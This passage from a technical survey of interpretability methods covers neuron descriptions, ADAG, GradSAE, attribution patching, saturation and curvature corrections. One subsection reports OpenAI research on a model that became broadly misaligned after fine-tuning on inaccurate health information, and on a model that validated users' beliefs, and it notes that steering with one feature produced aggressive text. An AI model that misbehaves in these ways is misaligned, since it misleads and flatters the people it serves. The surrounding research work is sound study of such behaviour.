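The choice of text also affects the result. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, seemed to respond to song titles on one dataset. The sentences that activated it most, out of 58,645 from Wikipedia, had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons also showed a consistent pattern within each dataset but not the same pattern across all of them. Attribution doesn't fix this if researchers apply it only to the top passages from one dataset.

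Even so, descriptions based on top-activating examples predict fairly well which texts activate a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked a language model to write five sentences that should activate a unit according to its description and five that should not. A description passed if the first group activated the unit more strongly on average. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6 percent of descriptions based on top-activating examples passed, compared with 71.2 percent of descriptions based on the tokens each neuron promotes. The test uses the strongest activation anywhere in a sentence, so a description can pass without identifying which word activated the unit.

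### Input and output profiles in ADAG

ADAG, the system from April 2026 whose input attributions appeared in the previous section, describes neurons by both scores together. For a neuron with activation $m$ on a prompt $x$, Arora and colleagues define an attribution profile made of two vectors:

$$\text{Attr}(m, x) = \left( x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}} \right)_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \text{Contrib}(m, x) = \left( m \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m} \right)_{j=1}^{K}.$$

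The first profile has one entry per input token, where $x^{(i)}$ is the token's embedding. The second has one entry for each of the $K$ highest output logits, with $K = 5$ by default. Both use RelP gradients instead of ordinary ones. ADAG computes profiles only for neurons that contribute more than a set fraction (0.5 percent by default) of the sum of those top logits, so the graph leaves out any neuron that has a clear trigger but no measurable contribution.

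The experiment on distant context, in which the eight preceding tokens were enough only in the first three layers, also examined how neurons affect the output. Arora and colleagues took 100 web documents of 128 tokens each and found, for every predicted token and every layer, the neuron that contributed most to the correct logit. In the lowest layer, more than half of these neurons were at positions earlier than the position making the prediction. A method that looks only at the token where a neuron fires would therefore miss the distant effects that early neurons tend to have, as well as the distant tokens that tend to drive late neurons.

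#### The BOS token

ADAG leaves the BOS token out of every input profile. The large scores BOS gets in the later layers are hard to interpret, probably because its vectors are identical in every text. With causal attention, the BOS position can attend only to itself. The only thing that varies is how much later positions attend to it, which depends on the other tokens.

Suppose an attention head normally gives BOS a weight of 0.9, and an unusual word draws most of that weight away. The word changes the head's output both by adding its own content and by reducing the contribution from BOS. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it credits the word only with the content it added. It attributes the remaining contribution from BOS to BOS, even though the word reduced it.

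A large BOS score therefore behaves rather like a bias term, and omitting it makes the profiles easier to read. But omitting it also hides cases where a token had its effect by shifting attention towards or away from BOS. Rerunning the model without the suspected word would include this effect, because the attention weights could then change.

#### Grouping and describing neurons

ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles. For each prompt where two neurons both appear, it computes one cosine similarity between their input attributions and another between their output contributions, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean is zero if either similarity is zero, so two neurons with the same trigger but opposite effects on the output score zero for that prompt.

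The method was designed to do this, and it did when Arora and colleagues tested it on questions about state capitals, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 64 groups, 0.0 percent of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposing contributions, compared with 10.3 percent when k-means, a standard clustering method, was applied to the joined profiles. However, the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within groups to similarity between them on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19.

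One language model then writes several descriptions of each group's input attributions, and a second model predicts the scores from each description alone. Each description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and real scores. The output contributions go through a similar process. To compare these descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues gave an expert the same information about eight hand-made groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit.

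| Mean correlation over eight groups | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contribution | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model matched the expert on triggers and did better on effects, but the comparison favours the model because its figures are for the best of 20 descriptions per group, chosen using the same grade that the table reports. In a separate test on input attributions, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the grades substantially. The expert's and model's scores can also differ much more on a single group than on average. For the input attributions of the neurons that promote "Austin", the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

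These grades measure how well a description predicts the attribution scores, so a description can get a high grade even if those scores are high for the wrong tokens.

Arora and colleagues tested the output side more strongly by also setting whole groups of neurons to zero. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. ADAG's descriptions trace two of the groups to the word "capital". Zeroing one changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 percent, while zeroing the other lowered the probability of "Austin" only to 87.9 percent. Tracing both groups to "capital" would not have shown which one the answer depended on.

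Several groups labelled with other places also passed the contribution threshold on this question. Silencing the one for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, left "Austin" at 96.1 percent, and silencing the one for Hilo, Hawaii, made no difference. Silencing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The experiment did not test inputs in the same way, for example by deleting the word "capital" and checking whether the first two groups stop activating.

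### Finding a trigger without gradients

Some methods look for a feature's trigger without using gradients, and one of these uses the weights instead. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares encoder rows with token embeddings, as described earlier, and decoder columns with the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. A feature counts as readable if its ten best-matching tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning, and if the match is concentrated on a few tokens.

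In Llama 3.1 8B, the method finds readable triggers for a large share of features in the first layers but for almost none after the first third of the model. The share of features with readable promoted tokens rises from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. The method stops finding triggers at roughly the depth where distant context starts to matter, which is where tracing would be most useful.

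In Gemma 2, both comparisons give a U-shaped curve, with many readable features in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle. The two comparisons are not really independent in this model, because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its SAEs have similar encoder and decoder vectors.

The paper supports the output half with interventions that silence readable features and, for comparison, features of matched size that fired at the same position. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, silencing the readable feature changed the logit of its best-matching token more than silencing the other feature did. As the paper notes, this can't validate the input half, because silencing a feature doesn't show what activated it.

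Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's weights can reveal what triggers it, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on the text Neuronpedia used. They wrote prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses and ran them through the model. This activated 62 percent of the features trained on the residual stream, but only 9.1 percent of those trained on MLP outputs. For 73 percent of the activated features, a BOS token followed by a single word was enough. Gemma's shared input and output embedding matrix may have helped, since it makes a promoted token more likely to be a trigger too. The experiment doesn't show whether the approach would work as well in Llama.

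#### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

A more direct approach is to insert the suspected trigger into other text and see whether the feature fires. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that appear to represent reasoning this way. They selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text, and found the tokens on which each feature was most active. They then inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually come before them.

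Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active. This range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and it uses the insertion method that affected each feature most. In the 14 combinations of the main experiment, between 23 and 66 percent of features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Many supposed reasoning features therefore respond to a few words, though some do so fairly weakly.

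For 248 features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had a language model guess what each feature detects and try to disprove that it detects reasoning. The model wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning passages to stop the feature from activating. It judged none of the 248 to be genuine reasoning features. Some fired on openings such as "Let's break down", others on formal phrases such as "We are given". The standard is strict, since a feature has to withstand up to ten rounds of attempted counterexamples, and Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning could be spread over many features.

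Token insertion gives causal evidence about the input, which neither top-activating examples nor weights can provide alone. It shows that a word can be enough to activate a feature, but not that the word caused the activation in a given passage. The candidate words also come from the positions where the feature fires, so the test may miss a distant cause unless the inserted context includes it. Gradient attribution ranks every token in the actual passage, including distant ones, but the ranking is an estimate that needs an intervention to confirm it. Researchers could therefore use attribution to choose which words to insert or delete, then test them.

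A language model can also write new text to activate a feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that does this from the feature's encoder direction. With eight attempts per feature, it activated 89 percent of 512 SAE features, and for 31 percent it exceeded the strongest activation found in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Like inserted tokens, generated text shows what can activate a feature, but not what activated it in an existing passage.

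### Ranking features by their effect on the output

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour often start from the features that are most active. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared this with ranking features by output contribution. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's activation at each token by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to it, then averages over the tokens:

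$$g_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} H_{n,c} \, \frac{\partial p(Y)}{\partial H_{n,c}},$$

where $H_{n,c}$ is the activation of feature $c$ at token $n$ and $p(Y)$ is the model's score for its answer $Y$. The attribution target is the answer, so $g_c$ says nothing about which words activated the feature.

They tested the ranking on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, using only questions the model had answered correctly. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and counted how many answers still matched exactly. A lower count meant the ranking was better at finding features that the answers depended on.

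| SAE and number of features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9, one feature | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9, ten features | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9, about 51 features | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, half of active features | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31, half of active features | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 25, about 26 features | 65.7% | 48.6% |

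The gradient ranking did better in every case. On average, only 18 percent of the top features by activation at layer 9 were also top features by GradSAE. Between two questions about the same passage, the top features by activation overlapped by 90 percent, while the top features by GradSAE overlapped by 50 percent. This makes sense because the passage makes up most of the prompt and so determines most of what is active, whereas the answer depends on the question.

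Zeroing many features at once shows that the ranking is useful as a whole, but not that each score matches its feature's effect. Steering was much less successful than zeroing. When Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's answer at most 8.0 percent of the time with GradSAE and 4.6 percent with the activation ranking.

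#### OpenAI's comparison

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied a similar score to unwanted behaviour at OpenAI. One of their models had been through fine-tuning on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in unrelated areas too. They collected 35 pairs of answers from it, one aligned and one misaligned for the same prompt. For SAE feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the score is

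$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation vector, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the answer. This is attribution patching with the average as the replacement. They averaged the score over the prompt and subtracted the result for the aligned answer from that for the misaligned one.

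Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each of the 100 features that had the largest differences. They compared these with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. More features in the first set could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and the average effect was larger. The same held in a second case, which used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

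The two rankings differ in what they compare as well as in method. The attribution ranking compares two answers from one model, while the activation ranking compares two models, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the closer match between the answers. The attribution score also uses the projection of the activation vector onto the decoder direction instead of the feature's own activation, so a feature that is off can still get a score. The steering results are causal evidence regardless of why the ranking succeeded.

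The same feature ranked first in both cases. Its top-activating examples were long political arguments, which alone could easily have led someone to label it a politics feature. But steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, and it increased misalignment by 53 percent in one case and undesirable validation by 40 percent in the other.

#### Describing a feature by its effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar mismatches in ordinary feature descriptions. They amplified a feature and two random features, one at a time, and asked a language model which of the three resulting sets of text matched the first feature's description. Chance accuracy was one third. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the model chose correctly for 49.2 percent of the descriptions based on top-activating examples and 56.5 percent of those based on promoted tokens, although the token-based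 descriptions had done worse on the input test described earlier. Descriptions that combined input and output information generally did better on both tests.

When 100 pairs of input and output descriptions were compared by hand, 41 percent were judged similar and 13 percent unrelated. In the rest, the output description was more general than the input description or added something to it. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words related to war, which makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

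### When the top feature explains little

A feature can contribute a lot to the output and still do little to explain it. David Udell's LessWrong post *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits* (2025) reports a negative result of this kind. Udell's team reimplemented a published algorithm that ranks SAE features by activation × gradient, with the loss as the target, and links them by their estimated effects on one another. They then checked, for five prompts, whether the top feature promoted tokens that matched the model's prediction.

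The top feature matched the model's prediction in two cases. It promoted closing brackets after "Copyright (C" and "question" after Hamlet's "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great" it promoted capitalised transition words, and for a song lyric whose next word is "hello" it promoted fragments of code. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", it promoted surnames of people called Michael. Udell counts this last case as a failure, though it seems at least half right for a model that predicted "Jordan".

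The links from the two successful features back to earlier features were no clearer. For each one, the three strongest earlier influences were two features with no apparent meaning and one for casual exclamations, and the two lists shared some features. Udell had wanted to find the reasons behind each prediction, but the graph did not show them.

This objection is more about explanation than causal accuracy, since a score can be right about the size of a feature's effect even when nobody understands the feature. Udell agrees that silencing a feature with a clear meaning usually has sensible effects on the logits, and GradSAE's results show that activation × gradient can find features that an answer depends on. Five prompts on a small, old model are also narrow evidence for a general conclusion, especially since each judgement depends mostly on one feature.

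SAEs describe the model one layer at a time, but Udell thinks explanatory circuits need features that span layers, like those of the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use. The evidence is that Anthropic used such transcoders to give a full account of how Claude adds two-digit numbers. Udell's team did not try them on the same five prompts, so differences in the models or tasks could also explain the contrast.

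## When the gradient misjudges the effect of a change

Gradient × input and attribution patching both estimate the effect of a change by multiplying the gradient at the actual input by the size of the change. But replacing a token is a large change, and the estimate goes wrong if the gradient varies between the old input and the new one.

In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each connection between the model's components affected its score on the task, then compared the estimates with the effects measured by activation patching. The estimates explained little of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit, with a slope of 0.531, suggested that the estimates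 were about twice too large. For one badly misjudged connection, the researchers made the change gradually and found that the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the full effect.

The ranking of the scores was more useful than their sizes. On two of three tasks, keeping the highest-scoring connections was better at recovering known circuits than a slower method based on activation patching. Someone who only wants a shortlist might therefore accept errors that would matter a lot to someone who wants to know how much each word contributed.

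### Closed gates

When a ReLU feature is off, its gradient is zero, so every token gets a score of zero, even one whose removal would switch the feature on. In the three-token example with a bias of −1, removing token 2 raises the feature's activation from 0 to 0.2.

The gate also causes errors when the feature is on. With the original bias of −0.5, token 1's score of 1.2 is much larger than the effect of removing the token, because the activation is only 0.4 and can't fall below zero.

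We can fix both cases by attributing the pre-activation, using the scores to predict its new value, and then applying the ReLU to the prediction. Without token 2, the predicted pre-activation is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Without token 1, it is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both predictions are exact here because everything below the ReLU is linear.

Gates inside the model are harder to deal with. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is nearly flat for negative inputs. At an input of −3, its slope is about −0.012. If removing a word raises the input from −3 to 1, the gradient predicts that the neuron's activation will fall by about 0.05, but it rises by 0.85. Choosing the feature's pre-activation as the target doesn't help, because the neuron lies between the word and the feature.

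A zero gradient can also come from the choice of output metric. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities differ from those of the unmodified run. On the unmodified run itself, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues avoided the KL divergence for this reason.

### Thresholds and TopK selection

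A JumpReLU feature drops straight to zero when its pre-activation falls below the threshold. Suppose the feature in the example has an activation of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3. Shrinking token 1's embedding by a tenth lowers the pre-activation by 0.12, to 0.28, and the feature switches off. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.12, but the activation actually drops by 0.4.

Taking the gradient at more points doesn't recover the difference. As the pre-activation falls from 0.4 to 0, the slope is 1 until the threshold at 0.3 and 0 after it, so adding up the slopes gives a drop of only 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the jump at the threshold, where the slope is undefined.

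Training these SAEs raises a related problem. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the activation is piecewise constant as a function of the threshold, so ordinary gradient descent can't train the threshold. Training relies instead on straight-through estimators, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also mentions. These replace the missing gradient with an artificial one that makes it possible to learn the threshold but doesn't show how much a feature's activation will change when a word changes.

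A TopK feature has no fixed threshold and fires only if its pre-activation is among the k highest. Suppose an SAE keeps two features and the three highest pre-activations are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, so the third feature is off. If removing a word lowers the second pre-activation to 1.3, the third feature switches on at 1.4, even though its own pre-activation hasn't changed. The word therefore gets a score of zero for the third feature whether the target is the activation or the pre-activation. Predicting the switch would require estimating the new pre-activation of every feature near the cutoff, with a backward pass for each, and then repeating the selection.

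These near ties are common in some SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active when they paraphrased a text. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent switched off, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, but also increased the share of examples with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff from 10 to 54 percent.

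The experiment did not involve gradients, and some of the features switched off because their own pre-activation fell to zero or below, not because a competitor overtook them. Still, a feature's distance from the cutoff, which is available from the forward pass, predicted moderately well which features would switch off at seven depths in GPT-2 (AUROC 0.73 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance). That distance is therefore an easy check on attribution scores, which are less reliable for features just above the cutoff.

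### Saturated attention

The softmax function turns attention scores into attention weights. With two positions and a score gap of 10, the leading position gets a weight of 0.99995. The slope of that weight with respect to the gap is $s(1-s)$, or about 0.000045. If rewording the input reduced the gap to zero, the gradient would predict a fall of about 0.0005 in the weight. The actual fall would be about 0.5, roughly a thousand times as large.

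Kramár and colleagues identified this as a major cause of missed components in 2024. When they ranked the parts of Pythia-12B, an open language model, by estimated effect on the output, many of the ones ranked far too low were keys and queries, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

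$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_k},$$

where $s_k$ are the original attention weights, $s'_k$ are the weights after the change, and $M$ is the target. In the two-position example, $s'_k - s_k$ is the true change of 0.5. The idea is the same as applying a feature's ReLU by hand. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP* ranks components by their effect on the output, but not how closely its estimates match the sizes of those effects. Its softmax correction is also hard to apply to input attribution. The correction handles the softmax immediately after the vector that changes, but a token's embedding affects a feature through the softmaxes of many layers, and all but the first would still rely on gradients.

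A more general remedy is to average the gradients at points between two inputs, as integrated gradients does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version for circuits that is meant for these flat regions. But *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that a straight path between the inputs can itself enter a flat region and stay there, so it uses a path that depends on the model instead.

### Softmax redistribution

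Gradients can vanish even when attention is split between positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes to 0 only if both scores are suppressed.

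The general formula shows why the gradient disappears. If $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the target $t$ with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Differences in $g$ are close to zero between positions with similar content, and positions with different content contribute little if their weights are small.

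The gradient is strictly correct in this example, because suppressing one score alone has no effect. It misleads only when used to judge whether the two positions matter together. The problem also affects only part of an input attribution. If a text contains both "colour" and "organise", a neuron for Commonwealth English could get the same information from each word, and the gradient would then miss each word's influence on where attention goes. But gradient × input would still credit both words for the content that attention copies from them.

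Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This makes the attention weights more even, so positions with different content have more influence on the gradient. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the third position's weight from 0.003 to 0.039 and makes the gradients of the first two scores several times larger. GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant and, like ADAG, halves the gradient at multiplications.

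Layer normalization needs this treatment because it also compensates for missing components. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one component makes the others larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed attention heads and found this kind of compensation, along with neurons that offset the removal.

Redistribution seems to be common. Edin and colleagues found cases among the most influential attention weights in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients. The softmax change may not account for most of this improvement. In one test with Gemma 2 2B, removing the softmax change lowered a measure of how well the scores identified the tokens behind an answer from 0.59 to 0.53, while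 removing the halving lowered it to 0.09. All of these results concern attribution of the model's output, not of a feature's activation.

### Cancellation between paths

A word can excite a feature through one path and suppress it through another. Suppose the true effects are +1.00 and −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the first path but 10 percent too large in magnitude for the second, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the word look a tenth as important as it is.

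Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation between paths hid some important neurons in Pythia-12B. Their method, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This removes the paths that run through the layer, which disturbs the cancellation. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates. For two of the neurons it improved most, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which points to strong cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect paths.

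Using GradDrop to trace a feature at layer 20 back to the input would take about 20 backward passes instead of one, and because it uses absolute values, the result wouldn't show whether a word raised or lowered the activation. Even without GradDrop, cancellation is often less of a problem when the question concerns many prompts, because the paths rarely cancel in the same way on each one, but someone explaining a single activation on a single text can't rely on this.

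The cancellation can be real, in which case it also affects exact measurements. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector if the rest acts in the opposite direction. In one model, replacing a single learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. By the same reasoning, a large score for one path from a word to a feature doesn't mean the word has a large overall effect.

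False negatives look just like unimportant components, so Kramár and colleagues also designed a check for them. They replace random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the results with and without each component in the subset. This gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the estimates missed. The same check should work for tokens. If replacing random groups of low-scoring tokens barely changes a feature's activation, the scores have probably not missed an important one.

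### Noisy gradients

A function can have a steep, erratic slope even if its value changes smoothly overall. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at any one point is almost useless for predicting the effect of moving $x$ from 0 to 1.

Something similar can happen in deep ReLU networks. The slope changes each time a neuron switches on or off, and many layers create many such switches. Researchers call gradients "shattered" when they have little in common at nearby inputs. Residual connections, which transformers use throughout, reduce the problem by giving the signal a direct route past each layer.

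SmoothGrad, a technique developed for image classifiers, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k).$$

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 averages out the ripples, and with enough copies the result approaches 1, the overall slope. The noise has to be wider than the ripples but narrower than the structure that matters. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass. For text, a noisy embedding no longer corresponds to any token.

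Averaging over noise does little to correct for saturation. In the attention example with a gap of 10, noise with a standard deviation of 1 only raises the average slope from 0.000045 to about 0.000075, because nearly all the noisy copies are still in the flat region.

### Estimating the error from curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, treats many of these failures as one problem, namely that the slope changes along the way. If a researcher changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the error of the gradient estimate is

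$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to $a$, which describes how the gradient changes. The first term is the error from this curvature. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to the cube of the size of $\delta$, provided the curvature doesn't change too abruptly.

For the function $a^2$, changing $a$ from 1 to 2 raises the value by 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the gradient's estimate of the change is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the curvature term adds 1, which brings the estimate to exactly 3.

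#### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, rather than from the nonlinearity at the component being changed, such as a neuron's GELU. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting neurons with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

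This is a problem for fixes that handle one nonlinearity at a time, including the exact softmax in AtP*. It also suggests that input attribution could be difficult, since a change to a token's embedding passes through every layer below the feature.

#### The reliability score

To flag estimates that may be wrong, Zhang and Wang divide the curvature term by the original estimate $\hat{\Delta}$:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

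A score near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. In the saturated attention example, the curvature term is about 0.0023 and the gradient estimate is about 0.00045, so the score is about 5.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects. It is therefore most useful for components with larger changes and effects, where mistakes matter most. A flag doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, but it is a reason to measure the effect.

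#### The correction

Adding the curvature term to the gradient estimate gives a corrected score:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the formula only needs its product with $\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). One backward pass computes the gradient $g$, and a second differentiates $g \cdot \delta$ to give $H\delta$. Together with the forward pass, this takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

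It helped more with some of Zhang and Wang's changes than with others. The table shows median relative errors for Pythia-410M, with the log-probability of the correct next token as the attribution target.

| Activation changed | Gradient estimate | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinearity | 4.3% | 4.0% |
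| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Neurons here are measured after the nonlinearity, so ordinary gradients already estimated their effects on the output fairly well. The effects of changing the residual stream were much harder to estimate, probably because replacing a whole vector is a larger change. Replacing a token's embedding also replaces a whole vector, so it is more like changing the residual stream than changing one neuron.

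The correction can also improve the ranking of individual components. One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated words, which helps the model work out which of two people a sentence will name next. The head had the seventh-largest measured effect on this task, but its gradient estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4, which put it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated that the estimate was unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

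#### Large changes

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large. On the same name-prediction task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22.3 to 47.5 percent. To address this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each one. The upper bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the error in Pythia fell to 18.0 percent.

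When attention is saturated, the correction has to be made in several steps. If the gap closes from 10 to 0, the gradient predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.0005, and a single correction raises that estimate only to 0.0027. Five corrected steps give 0.45, close to the true fall of 0.5. The problem was detectable from the reliability score, even though one correction could not fix it.

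More steps do not always help much. In Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error for the top five heads from 19.8 to 3.5 percent on the name task, but only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent on fact completion. On nine tasks with smaller models, five steps were about as accurate as integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, with the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama, which they estimated would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

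Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This doesn't contradict Edin and colleagues' results, because GIM estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing one component. A method can estimate one of these effects well and the other poorly, so a researcher has to decide which change the score should describe.

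#### What this means for sparse features

Nearly all of these tests attribute outputs to attention heads, neurons or the residual stream. An appendix adds SAE features from two layers of GPT-2 Small, on the name task. Even without the correction, gradient estimates of these features' effects on the output had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects, and the correction reduced the average error by 81 to 86 percent. This supports using gradients to estimate a feature's effect on the output, at least on that task, but it doesn't test whether they can identify the words that activated the feature.

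In that direction, the SAE's encoder becomes part of the calculation, and Zhang and Wang leave the encoder's added curvature for future work. Their theory assumes a smooth target, but a feature's activation isn't smooth. When a ReLU feature is off, its gradient and curvature are both zero, so the correction adds nothing. Removing a token in small steps can help. In the three-token example with a bias of −1, removing token 2 in five steps gives an estimate of 0.18, close to the true activation of 0.2, because the feature is already on when the last three steps begin. But no number of steps will recover the jump in a JumpReLU feature.

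Using the pre-activation as the target avoids the encoder's nonlinearity. The theory should then apply to the path from the words to the feature in a model with smooth nonlinearities such as GELU. It is an open question whether the correction works as well there as it does for outputs, and replacing an entire embedding may be a large enough change to need several steps.

### Using a few exact measurements

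Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to every estimate they did not check. If the errors in the sample are −2, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, they lower each remaining estimate by 0.2. Using the median keeps the one very large error from distorting the correction. They use their remaining exact measurements to replace the largest estimates.

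For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time measuring only the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used corrections learned from earlier prompts to cut the error in attention heads' average effects on factual completions by 75 to 79 percent. These experiments again attributed the model's output, and the paper doesn't apply the method to words that activate a feature.

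In input attribution, it is often practical to remove each token in turn and measure the effect. Checking only the ten highest-scoring tokens takes ten forward passes. Estimating the errors of unchecked tokens would be more useful for texts of many thousands of tokens, where measuring every token takes too long.

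## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

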